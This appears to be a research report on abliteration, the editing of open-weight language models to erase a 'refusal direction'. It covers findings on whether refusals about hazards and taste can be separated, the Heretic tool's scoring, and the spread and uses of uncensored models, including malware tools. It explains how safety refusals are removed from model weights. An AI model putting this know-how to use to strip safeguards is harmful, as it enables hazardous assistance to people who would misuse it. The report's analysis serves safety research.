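Arditi and colleagues treated refusal as a single behaviour in 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Abliteration removes the refusal direction they found, and this removes refusals about both weapons and erotica. Later research suggests two reasons. Models seem to produce many of their refusals in much the same way, and the usual method of finding the direction averages over requests on many subjects, which hides any differences between subjects.

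### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A direction is a pattern in which certain numbers in a list rise and others fall in fixed proportions. A list can contain a lot of the pattern, a little or none.

Arditi and colleagues recorded the lists of numbers that each model computed internally while processing harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged the lists for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the refusal direction. Averaging mostly removes the details of individual requests, such as a mention of a bank or a virus, and keeps what the harmful requests have in common.

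The team then checked that this direction controls refusals and doesn't just accompany them. Erasing it made the models answer requests they would normally have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Abliteration edits a model's weights to erase the refusal direction. The edit applies to every request, regardless of subject. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing would cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the edited models scored about as well as the originals on most standard tests.

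The tests did not separate refusals by subject either. The team found the direction using harmful instructions from four public collections, then tested the modified models on 100 other harmful requests. They reported one overall refusal score for each model, which shows that most refusals disappeared but not whether they were harder to remove on some subjects. The team describes the work as closer to an "existence proof" than to a careful study of how best to find the direction.

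The edit also left the models able to refuse when instructed to. Meta supplied Llama 2 with a system prompt, text placed before every conversation, that told the model to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the edited 70-billion-parameter model complied with 4.4% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 62.9% without it. A maker could restore chosen limits this way, for example by telling an abliterated model to refuse help with weapons, but anyone who downloads the model can delete the instruction.

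### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how one edit can remove several kinds of refusal. Suppose that the signal for a refusal consists of only four numbers. The first stands for whatever all refusals share, and each of the others belongs to one subject:

- weapons: (3, 1, 0, 0)
- sex: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- politics: (3, 0, 0, 1)

A signal's squared length, the sum of the squares of its numbers, measures its size. Each of these three signals has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10. Their average is (3, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which has a squared length of 9⅓.

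The share of a signal that disappears along with a direction is the square of their dot product (the two lists multiplied number by number, then added up) divided by the product of their squared lengths. For the weapons signal and the average, the dot product is 3 × 3 + 1 × ⅓ = 9⅓, so the share is 9⅓ × 9⅓ ÷ (10 × 9⅓), or about 0.93. Removing the average therefore takes away about 93% of the weapons signal and the same share of the other two.

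A maker who objects only to political refusals might remove the political direction instead. This would still remove 81% of the weapons signal, because the total for politics and weapons is 3 × 3 = 9, and 9² ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.81. The maker could also remove only the fourth number, which is specific to politics. That would leave the weapons signal intact but remove only 1 of the 10 units of the political signal, so the model would probably still refuse political questions.

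| What the maker removes | Weapons signal lost | Sexual signal lost | Political signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all three | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| The political direction | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Only what is peculiar to politics | 0% | 0% | 10% |

These figures assume that the shared part is large. If the first number were 1 instead of 3, removing the political direction would remove only 25% of the weapons signal, but removing the average would still remove 67%. If the signals shared nothing, removing the political direction would leave the weapons signal intact, while removing the average would remove a third of it. So removing an average over mixed examples somewhat weakens refusals on every subject in the mix, even in a model that keeps them completely separate. When the shared part is large, refusals on other subjects weaken even if the maker uses examples from only one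 subject.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, found the same trade-off in real models. To remove false refusals while keeping refusals of harmful requests, they used harmless requests that a model tends to refuse to calculate a separate false-refusal direction. Removing this direction from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ended the false refusals in their main test but raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. They then removed only the part of the direction that did not overlap with the direction for harmful requests. This kept compliance with harmful requests to 3.1%. The model answered 65.6% of the harmless requests in the main test, up from 14.8% originally, but still refused the rest.

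That result is better than the toy example suggests, although other models gained less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from answering 4.7% of the harmless requests to 30.5%. The remaining false refusals can be hard to remove because some harmless requests resemble harmful ones in substance as well as wording. After the careful version of the edit, the smaller model still declined to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. It answered once the team let the edit remove more of the shared part. Wang and colleagues were separating false refusals from justified ones, and a maker who wants to separate refusals about erotica from refusals about weapons faces a similar problem, though not necessarily of the same size.

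### Several directions for the same refusals

Researchers soon found that more than one direction can control refusal, so the single-direction claim does not hold in its simplest form. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by trial and correction instead of by averaging. They started with a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it changed little else. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found groups of such directions, each built from up to five basic ones. Mixtures of the basic directions generally worked too, though less reliably as the number of basic directions grew.

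Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later stages of the network combine what earlier stages kept separate. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one could weaken the other at later stages. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the other as strong as before at every stage. Several refusal directions passed this test. In a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together prevented more refusals than removing the one direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.

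This evidence shows that refusal has more than one mechanism, but not that the mechanisms divide by subject. The team searched for every direction using the same mixed set of harmful requests and the same target answers, and judged each direction by how many harmful requests the model answered overall. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the directions could be. Each direction switches off refusal in general, and none is known to govern weapons or sex in particular, so having several is no more useful than having one to someone who wants to keep hazard refusals.

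### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The categories include help with crimes, hate speech, "inappropriate topics" and professional advice. Others cover requests that a model cannot fulfil, such as those that leave out necessary information or treat the model as a person with a body. This report does not count replies to such requests as refusals, but they are a useful comparison.

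Different kinds of refusal have different directions. Joad and colleagues compared these directions using the cosine, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two unrelated ones. In Gemma, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, but much of the variety comes from comparing requests the model should not answer with requests it cannot answer. The directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine of 0.92, and those for crime and inappropriate topics had one of 0.81, while the cosine for crime and incomplete requests was only 0.40. The signals in the toy calculation have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, so their shared part is roughly realistic for crime and hate speech but somewhat too large for crime and inappropriate topics.

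Inappropriate topics are the study's closest category to value refusals, since Joad and colleagues describe them as governed by contextual norms. The result most relevant to makers of uncensored models therefore comes from removing a single direction based on safety refusals. For each category, the team used 47 requests that Gemma had refused before the edit.

| Kind of request | Still refused by Gemma | Still refused by Llama | Still refused by Qwen |
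|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Treating the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Tasks the model cannot perform | 45% | 38% | 28% |

The edit affected refusals about crime and inappropriate topics almost equally, but many of the "cannot" replies remained. The Gemma column is the most reliable, because the team chose the requests based on Gemma's behaviour and did not check that the other two models refused all of them before the edit. With 47 requests per category, differences of a few points mean little.

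Joad and colleagues also tried removing the direction for one category at a time, which is closer to what a selective maker would want. This mostly had very little effect. Removing the direction for inappropriate topics from Gemma ended about 2% of all safety refusals, so it cannot have ended many in that category. When removing a category's direction did work, it also affected refusals outside that category. Removing the crime direction from Qwen ended 57% of safety refusals, but also 30% of the "cannot" replies.

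The toy calculation would not have predicted the weak results in Gemma. If the share of the signal lost predicted behaviour, removing the hate-speech direction would have ended most refusals about crime as well, but it ended 0.4% of refusals overall. A model may need only a fraction of its usual signal to refuse, or other mechanisms may take over when one direction is gone. The calculation explains why the signals overlap, but it can't be used to predict how many refusals a given edit will end.

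Directions from mixed examples worked more broadly. In Joad and colleagues' main table, a mixed direction ended between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Those figures are for the best of several mixtures. Mixtures with equal numbers of examples from all 11 categories averaged between 27% and 46%. Varied examples help an edit remove many kinds of refusal, but variety alone is not enough to remove nearly all refusals.

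### How a model refuses and whether it refuses

Adding the directions gave a more uniform result than removing them. At the highest strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. As the team increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together along similar curves, whichever direction they used.

The wording of the refusals did change. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma replied that it was not a person and could not act in the world. With the crime direction, it replied that stealing was wrong. A language model classified all the refusals produced with the first direction as appeals to Gemma's own limits, and 88% of those produced with the second as appeals to safety or ethics.

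*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this distinction more directly in the same Gemma model. It compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions, such as its system prompt. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. When the harmful-content direction was added to questions about the model's instructions, the model still refused most of them but gave different reasons. Words and phrases about harm, danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Adding a random direction of the same strength had no such effect.

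A difference between two refusal directions may affect only the explanation a model gives when it refuses. Such a difference would not help someone who wants to remove political refusals but keep weapons refusals, because the model would still refuse both kinds of request, with different explanations.

Khindkar and Povarova also found that they could reduce one kind of refusal with little or no effect on the other. They identified internal features associated with each kind and switched off one set at a time. Switching off the features for harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals about the model's instructions at 100%. Switching off the other set cut refusals about the instructions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

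This is evidence of separation, though weaker than the percentages suggest. The experiment counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. When a language model judged the replies about the instructions, formal refusals had fallen from 65% to 40%, but they were mostly replaced by polite evasions. The share of replies that were neither refusals nor evasions rose only from 0% to 10%. The experiment used just 10 to 20 requests of each kind. It also compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, which are further apart than weapons and erotica.

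### How much of the bundling comes from averaging

The best test of the difference is to change the examples while keeping the model the same. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, did this with political refusals in Chinese models. They used the same kind of direction as abliteration, but they adjusted the model's activity while it was running and didn't change its weights, so the result was not an abliterated model. They compared requests about sensitive Chinese politics that the model refused with other requests that it answered.

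Their largest model, an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen, originally refused 92% of the political test questions and 99% of harmful requests. When the researchers calculated the direction from a narrow set of examples about China, using a plain difference of averages, political refusals fell to 33%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, to 81%. When they used more varied examples and a calculation that gave clearer cases more weight and allowed for ordinary variation among answered requests, political refusals fell to 24% and refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99%. The model was the same in both cases, so the drop in refusals of harmful requests came from how the researchers calculated the direction.

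The same improved method worked less well on two models with 4 billion parameters. In one, political refusals fell from 89% to 33% and refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 55%. In the other, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78%. García-Ferrero and colleagues think that small models represent different refusals in similar ways because they lack the large model's capacity to keep them separate. That is plausible, but the large model also has a different architecture, and three models are too few to settle the question.

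Even in the large model, selective removal lowered the score on an engineering exam from 77% to 68%. Refusals about Chinese politics may also be unusually easy to separate, since they follow a government's policy and could come from different training data than refusals about fraud or malware. The study did not try to separate refusals about sexual content from those about hazards, but its results make it hard to argue that value and hazard refusals are always inseparable. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) tried removing refusals in a single domain across 24 models and likewise found that this worked much better in some models than in others.

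More closely matched examples don't always produce a cleaner direction. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) describes an attempt to isolate refusal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, so that the topic would cancel out. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, this produced no working direction, while an ordinary comparison with unrelated harmless requests produced one that removed refusals completely. The successful direction must therefore have depended on something that the matching cancelled out. A hobbyist who carefully paired political questions might end up with an edit that had no effect.

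Developers can train a model so that its refusals are easier to separate. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a model that learned to begin each refusal with a marker for its category. Preventing the model from producing one marker reduced refusals in that category, so whoever ran the model could control each category separately. Most makers of uncensored releases start from models without such markers and would have to add them through further training.

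The evidence suggests that the overlap between refusals exists in the models themselves, especially small ones. Refusals about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics have similar directions even when researchers calculate each direction separately, and a single edit removes all three. But the overlap is incomplete, and in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen, a plain average can remove hazard refusals that a better calculation would have spared. How much the overlap and the averaging each contribute to a particular uncensored release is unknown, because it depends on the model and on the examples its maker used.

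Makers have had little help in using the differences to remove only some refusals. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, most later versions of the technique are meant to reduce damage to a model's other abilities and still assume a single refusal direction. Heretic automates the choice of edit but does not prompt its user to choose which refusals to keep. A maker who runs a standard tool on a mixed set of harmful requests therefore tends to remove hazard and value refusals together, even from a model in which they could be separated.

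## Heretic: an automated tool that scores every refusal alike

Weidmann released Heretic on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025. The program automates abliteration by trying many versions of the edit on a model and scoring each one. It searches for versions that make the model refuse few requests from a list of "harmful" ones while changing little else about it. Users do not need to understand how language models work.

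### What the program measures

The score has two parts, the first of which is a count of refusals. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the program sends the altered model 100 harmful requests and counts the replies that contain any of 33 stock phrases near the beginning.

The second part guards against models that refuse nothing only because they produce gibberish. KL divergence measures how much the altered model's probabilities for the next word differ from the original's, with zero meaning no difference. Heretic calculates it for the first word or part-word of the reply to each of 100 harmless requests and takes the average.

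On the GitHub page for Heretic, Weidmann compared three altered versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B with the original:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | KL divergence on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Labonne's abliterated version | 3 | 1.04 |
| huihui-ai's abliterated version | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic's version | 3 | 0.16 |

All three altered versions refuse equally rarely, so Heretic's only advantage is its lower divergence (last column). Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, treats a divergence below 0.1 as excellent and one above 1.0 as a significant change. Heretic's version is close to the first threshold, and Labonne's is just above the second. Heretic's results varied by model when Young ran it on eight of them, with divergence ranging from 0.043 to 1.646.

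### A bomb and an insult

Suppose the list of harmful requests includes one for bomb-making instructions and another for a cruel insult. Each refusal adds one to the count, whichever request the altered model refuses.

A maker who wanted to keep hazard refusals would therefore get a worse score for succeeding. If 20 of the 100 requests were serious hazards and the other 80 were matters of taste, a perfectly selective version would refuse only the 20. It would still look poor beside the versions in Weidmann's table, which refuse 3. The second measure would not make up for this, because it covers only harmless requests and so doesn't penalize an edit that makes the model explain how to build a bomb.

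The program might still offer the selective version as a compromise if that version changed harmless replies less than the others did. But a model maker could not tell from the two numbers whether it had kept 20 refusals selectively or at random.

The requests are less ambiguous than Weidmann's quotation marks around "harmful" suggest. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested its edited models on 972 harmful requests, most of them from published safety tests, and 44 of these matched, exactly or nearly, a request in the collection it had used to run Heretic. A novelist who only wants love scenes may therefore publish a model whose edit Heretic chose by how well the model answered the kind of request that safety researchers use.

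The count also depends on wording. Young's 2025 comparison used a similar method, with a list of phrases that included "illegal" and "unethical" as well as "sorry" and "I cannot". A full answer that also mentions that the act is illegal would therefore count as a refusal. An edit that removed both the refusal and the warning would score better than one that removed only the refusal, even though a user might want the warning.

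The phrase count also misses refusals that don't use a listed phrase. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* checked the count against WildGuard, a separate model that classifies replies as refusals or not. The two agreed on average but differed by about 7 percentage points for a typical model. One contributor to Heretic reported a much larger gap, with 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests by the phrase count and more than 33 by a language model acting as judge. Nobody has reviewed that report, but it is a reason not to read "3 in 100" as an exact figure.

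### The objective stayed when the method changed

The previous section traced much of the bundling to the refusal direction and the way makers calculate it. Heretic 2.0 no longer looks for a direction by default. It uses arbitrary-rank ablation, which adjusts parts of the network so that their output for harmful requests becomes more like their output for harmless ones, while the output for harmless requests stays the same.

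This method could treat different kinds of refusal differently, because it does not require them to share a single signal. Better knowledge of how models refuse has improved the edit, but the method still uses one group of harmful requests and has the same aim for all of them, so it targets refusals to write ransomware as much as refusals to write erotica.

A single count also hides which refusals survive. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* edited older and newer releases from the same model families. After the direction-based edits, the newer of two Gemma models kept more refusals than the older one. The whole increase came from requests for malicious code, and the newer model kept fewer refusals on the public safety tests. Somebody who published that edited model would have unintentionally released one that was relatively cautious about malware. They might not have noticed, because the requests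 used to steer the edit came from a different collection.

### What happened to the supply

Before Heretic, abliterating a model required some programming and some knowledge of the model's internal workings. 10a Labs found no Heretic models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's original uncensored models. The share was 54% in the first months of 2026.

Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055 after the release. At the earlier pace of about 29 new producers a month, it would have grown by only about 130 in that time.

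Heretic probably doesn't account for all of this increase. If it made 54% of the 338 models a month, other methods made about 155, still well above the old total of 89. Interest in uncensored models may have been growing anyway, and new open-weight models kept arriving for people to alter. But some of the 155 could be Heretic models that their makers did not label. 10a Labs could not identify the technique for 21% of all the originals, and for another 17% it could identify abliteration but not the tool.

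Heretic's users also published more models, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on refusal-filtered data. Just under half of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days. That pace probably left little time to consider which refusals each model should keep.

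### Whether the default decides

These figures suggest that many makers let the program's default decide which refusals to remove. Someone who writes a keyword filter or collects harmful requests has to look at some refusals and may find one that seems worth keeping, but someone who runs Heretic with its default settings need not see any. The score then favours removing every refusal, whether or not the maker would have chosen that.

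Heretic's default may reflect what makers already want and have little influence of its own. Heretic advertises "fully automatic censorship removal", so the people who download it presumably want censorship removed. Most makers, including Hartford in 2023, also aimed at every refusal before Heretic existed. 10a Labs did not ask makers what they wanted, so its figures cannot settle the question. The default is likely to matter most for makers with weak preferences, such as someone who cares about fiction and has never thought about nerve gas, and least for those who agree with Weidmann.

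Makers could also supply different examples, because the program is open and the edit depends on the requests it receives. *Vinay-Umrethe/heretic*, another version of the tool on GitHub, is advertised as not only removing censorship but also suppressing "slop", the stock phrasing typical of machine-written text, and reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. If examples can be used to target sycophancy, they can presumably be used to target refusals of erotica.

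Changing the example requests would not be enough to make Heretic selective. If a maker replaced the harmful requests with requests for erotica, the program would no longer count a refusal to explain how to build a bomb as a failure, but it would not count the loss of that refusal as a failure either. Refusals on different subjects overlap inside many models, so the edit could remove the bomb refusal anyway, and neither of the program's two measures would show it. A selective maker would need a third measure, of how many hazard refusals remain, and would have to decide which requests to include in it. The work by García-Ferrero and colleagues on Chinese political refusals shows that selective removal is feasible in some models. It still takes a small research project, and Heretic appeals to its users because it spares them that work.

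### huihui-ai and the price of a crude edit

Some prolific makers, such as the account huihui-ai, do not use Heretic. Its version of Gemma came third in Weidmann's comparison, counting the unaltered Gemma. By March 2026, huihui-ai had published 192 altered models of its own, 61% of them based on Chinese models. Other accounts had repackaged these into about 1,800 copies, so one maker's method reached a large part of the field.

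huihui-ai is frank about the method. The description of its abliterated Qwen3.5-27B, a model from Alibaba with about 216,000 downloads when an independent tester examined it, calls the technique a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation". It takes one refusal direction, chosen by a rule of thumb, and removes it without checking whether a different one would have worked better or done less damage.

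The altered model scored 83.8% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects, compared with 84.4% for the original, which may be no real difference. The altered model lost much more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body.

The tester suspected that the crude method was to blame and predicted that it accounted for about three quarters of the loss. To find out, the tester altered the same model again with the more careful procedure of Arditi and colleagues, which compares many candidate directions and rejects those that disturb harmless replies. The tester then ran all three models under the same conditions:

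| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | TruthfulQA, one correct answer | TruthfulQA, several correct answers | Refusals of 39 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 58.4% | 35 |
| huihui-ai's version | 34.5% | 51.3% | 7 |
| Careful version | 35.3% | 52.2% | 0 |

The prediction was wrong. On questions with several correct answers, huihui-ai's version lost 7.0 points and the careful one lost 6.2, so the crude method explained only about an eighth of the loss, and most of it came from abliteration itself. The extra care mainly reduced refusals. These results cover one model and a short list of harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found smaller losses in most of the models they tested.

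The tester's explanation is that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and safety training makes models cautious about the same subjects. An edit that removes this caution may also remove some of the model's resistance to popular falsehoods. Heretic's second measure could easily miss this, because it is based only on how the model begins its replies to harmless requests. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that a low divergence did not guarantee that a model kept its abilities. In Young's earlier comparison of four tools, the effect on school mathematics test scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model.

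### Does concern for quality favour selectivity?

Makers and their users care about quality. In one comment that Weidmann chose to quote, a user praises a Heretic model for keeping its intelligence while answering requests the original would reject. If removing refusals makes a model less truthful, a maker might remove fewer of them.

The TruthfulQA result gives that idea some support, but only for caution about false claims and stereotypes, which seems to protect accuracy. Many makers regard that caution as political bias. The result gives no reason to think that keeping a refusal to write ransomware would make a model more truthful. Selective edits can also harm a model's performance, as the lower engineering exam score in García-Ferrero and colleagues' experiment showed.

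So far, makers have competed to remove all refusals with the fewest side effects. Weidmann's table ranks three versions with 3 refusals each by how little else changed. The independent tester counted the careful version's zero refusals as an improvement on huihui-ai's seven, without asking what the seven were about. A maker who accepts a few more refusals to limit damage to the model is choosing based on quality, and the refusals that remain are whichever ones the gentler edit failed to remove.

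## Dolphin and its users: why one fully stripped release suits many demands

Software developers who want an uncensored model tend to choose one that is easy to install, and many have chosen Dolphin, the family of models Hartford made after WizardLM-Uncensored. 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or run one by default, and found 1,643. Dolphin models powered 499 (30%) of them, and huihui-ai's models powered 109.

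10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, a popular program for running language models on an ordinary computer. Dolphin is in Ollama's registry, a catalogue of ready-to-run models, so a developer can add Dolphin to an application with a single command. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before Heretic increased the supply of models, at about the time Ollama's registry matured.

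Convenience explains so much of Dolphin's use that the 499 applications are weaker evidence than they seem that developers wanted refusals removed. 10a Labs calls the removal of safeguards a deliberate design choice in the applications it found. But a developer who wanted a free model that ran at home may have picked Dolphin because it was the first one that worked, without thinking about refusals.

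### What developers build

10a Labs sorted the applications by function. It did not ask developers which refusals had bothered them, so the last column of this table is inferred from what each kind of program does.

| Kind of application | Share of the 1,643 | Refusals likely to get in its way |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots | 37% | Any, depending on the user |
| Security tools | 16% | Hazard refusals, such as those about breaking into systems |
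| Document processing | 16% | False refusals of documents that mention crime or violence |
| Sexual role-play and storytelling | 6% | Value refusals |
| Coding and other specialised tools | The rest | Probably false refusals, for the most part |

An uncensored model can be useful even for document processing. If a program summarises thousands of court records overnight, nobody is there to reword the request when the model refuses to summarise a murder trial. The program's developer would probably be content with a model that still refused to write ransomware.

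The same model can serve very different programs. One GitHub user built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on one version of Dolphin, and some developers of sexual chatbots also used Dolphin. According to 10a Labs, the hacking tools needed no further changes to the model. Their developer supplied the malicious purpose through prompts, connected tools and interface design.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It put none in a harmless class, so a novelist's writing aid would count as ambiguous. The malicious class covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only 257 applications were security tools and 9 were dedicated malware generators, so at least 145 of the malicious applications were something else. No human checked this sorting either.

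If the figure is roughly right, a version of Dolphin that still refused hazardous requests would have been unsuitable for the malicious applications and many of the legitimate security tools. A large share of the other applications would have worked about as well with it as with the version they used.

### Role-play

GitHub is a poor place to measure role-play because people who want to talk to a fictional character can use an existing program without writing their own. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed there, and programming made up 15% to 20%. They suggest that open models appeal to role-players partly because content filters constrain these models less.

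These figures cover open models in general. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025 for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Most of the role-play therefore took place on models that nobody had altered to remove refusals, and by late 2025 closed models handled about 42% of all role-play on the service. The category also mixes adult content, role-playing games and creative dialogue, and the labeling software read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample.

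OpenRouter's records don't include models that people run on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often host themselves. Makers of uncensored releases also favour small models; 41% of the repositories 10a Labs found hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues found that sexual role-play was among the uses these makers advertised most. So role-play is clearly a large part of the demand for open models and probably of the demand for uncensored ones, but nobody has measured how much of that role-play an ordinary model would refuse.

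### What users say they want

The best evidence of motives comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models at home. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 of its discussions from March 2023 to January 2025. Members complained of "paternalistic" safety filters, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things, and defended the role-play as a safer outlet than conventional pornography. They also wanted to set their own safety standards, which is close to Hartford's idea of composable alignment.

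Much of the appeal of open models to members was unrelated to refusals. They wanted privacy, no usage fees, and a model that would not change without notice. They also found open models hard to install, and one called the process a "usability nightmare", which helps explain why a model that comes ready to use in Ollama is so popular. The study covers only people who post on one forum, and a single researcher did all the coding, so it can show which motives exist but not how common each is.

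Security work is another source of demand. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes how Hugging Face responded when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The company tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, then used GLM 5.2, an open model, apparently in its ordinary form. So a defender may need a model with fewer refusals than the commercial services offer, but an unaltered open model may be enough. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news site, cites Weidmann as saying that most of the demand for models without safeguards comes from legitimate research. The applications on GitHub don't support this, since general chatbots are the largest group and a quarter of the applications looked malicious.

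A survey experiment suggests that many people dislike refusals whatever the reason for them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions, and partial compliance, in which a model meets only part of a request, drew the least negative. How the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgements of it, while whether the user in the scenario meant well or badly accounted for almost none. The participants were not users of uncensored models, but if those users react similarly, a label such as "refuses less" will appeal to people who have never worked out which refusals they mind.

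Hardly any maker advertises a model that gives general information about a dangerous subject but withholds the operational details that could hurt somebody. The result on partial compliance also suggests that such a model might annoy its users less than one that refuses outright.

### Five groups and ten categories

According to 何, Andy Arditi, one of the researchers who found the refusal direction, wants research on ways to customise models without removing all their safeguards. Arditi sees this as a middle course between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits. Some of the forum members in Lee and colleagues' study would probably have been happy with such a model, but not all with the same one.

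Suppose refusals fall into ten categories and five groups of users each object to two of them, with no overlap. One group objects to refusals about sex and violence in fiction, another to refusals about elections and religion. To give each group exactly what it asked for, a maker would have to publish five releases. At the average of 2.4 copies per original, people would have to build, name and explain 5 × 2.4 = 12 packages. A single release that refused nothing would satisfy all five groups with an average of 2.4 packages.

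Selective releases also serve new users less well than a full release does. Ten categories can form 45 different pairs, so if a sixth group picked its two at random, the chance that any existing selective release suited it would be only one in nine, whereas the full release would suit it immediately.

The example favours total removal because somebody objects to refusals in each of the ten categories. Real complaints may be concentrated in a few. If most users minded only false refusals and refusals about sex and politics, one release that removed those would satisfy most people, and it would also need only 2.4 copies. Security testers and a few others would still want the full version, so the maker would publish two models even though the full one alone would satisfy everyone who downloads them.

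A version that still refused to write ransomware would mainly benefit people who download neither version, such as ransomware victims. A novelist gains nothing from that refusal and may be slightly worse off if the model also refuses to help with a plot about hackers. So even users who would never ask for ransomware have a slight reason to prefer the fully stripped version.

The forum members in Lee and colleagues' sample worried little about misuse, on the grounds that there will always be bad actors whether or not the models are available. Anyone who believes that will see little point in accepting a model that refuses some requests in order to hinder them. Other users might still choose the selective version on principle.

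Businesses are a partial exception. A company with a public chatbot may be blamed for what the chatbot writes, so it has a reason to want the model to refuse hazardous requests. It can start from the unaltered model, or take a fully stripped release and add its own instructions or filter. Adding a limit takes less skill than removing one from the weights, so the fully stripped release is more adaptable even for a developer who wants some limits.

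The forum also shows that users can get the models they care about. After one member shared a model called WizardVicunaLM, others asked for it in different sizes and then donated the computing power to train them. Volunteers could presumably organise in the same way to train a model that writes erotica but refuses to write malware. Weak demand, as well as technical difficulty, therefore probably helps explain why such selective releases are so rare.

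### How copies reach users

Most people cannot run an original release until someone compresses it. 10a Labs found that application developers draw mainly on models already compressed and listed in a registry, and that the number of originals on Hugging Face matters much less. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5% of accounts received over 60% of all downloads of altered models, and that the top 20 accounts received nearly 86%. A maker without a following therefore depends heavily on other accounts to spread a release.

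The three accounts behind most of the compressed copies choose models in different ways:

| Account | Share of copies | How it chooses models |
|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 36% | Takes requests from users, in about 3,000 public discussions |
| Triangle104 | 11% | Looks for words linked to uncensoring in names and descriptions |
| A third account | 4% | Converts models of every kind; only 6% of its output is uncensored |

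Triangle104 looked for models using words such as "uncensored", which favored models with that label. The search would have missed a model described as "good for romance fiction, still refuses weapons questions". Its maker could have added "uncensored" to the description, but that would have misled users who expected a model without limits.

A request system is more open because anyone, including a model's maker, can ask for any model. It still favours releases that many people know and want, which works against a model built for one group out of five. The label hardly matters for the account that converts everything. About a quarter of producers also repackage models, so a maker who wants compressed copies of a selective release can make them without help. Labels seem to make general releases easier to find, but a determined maker could overcome that advantage.

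### Which releases Hugging Face removes

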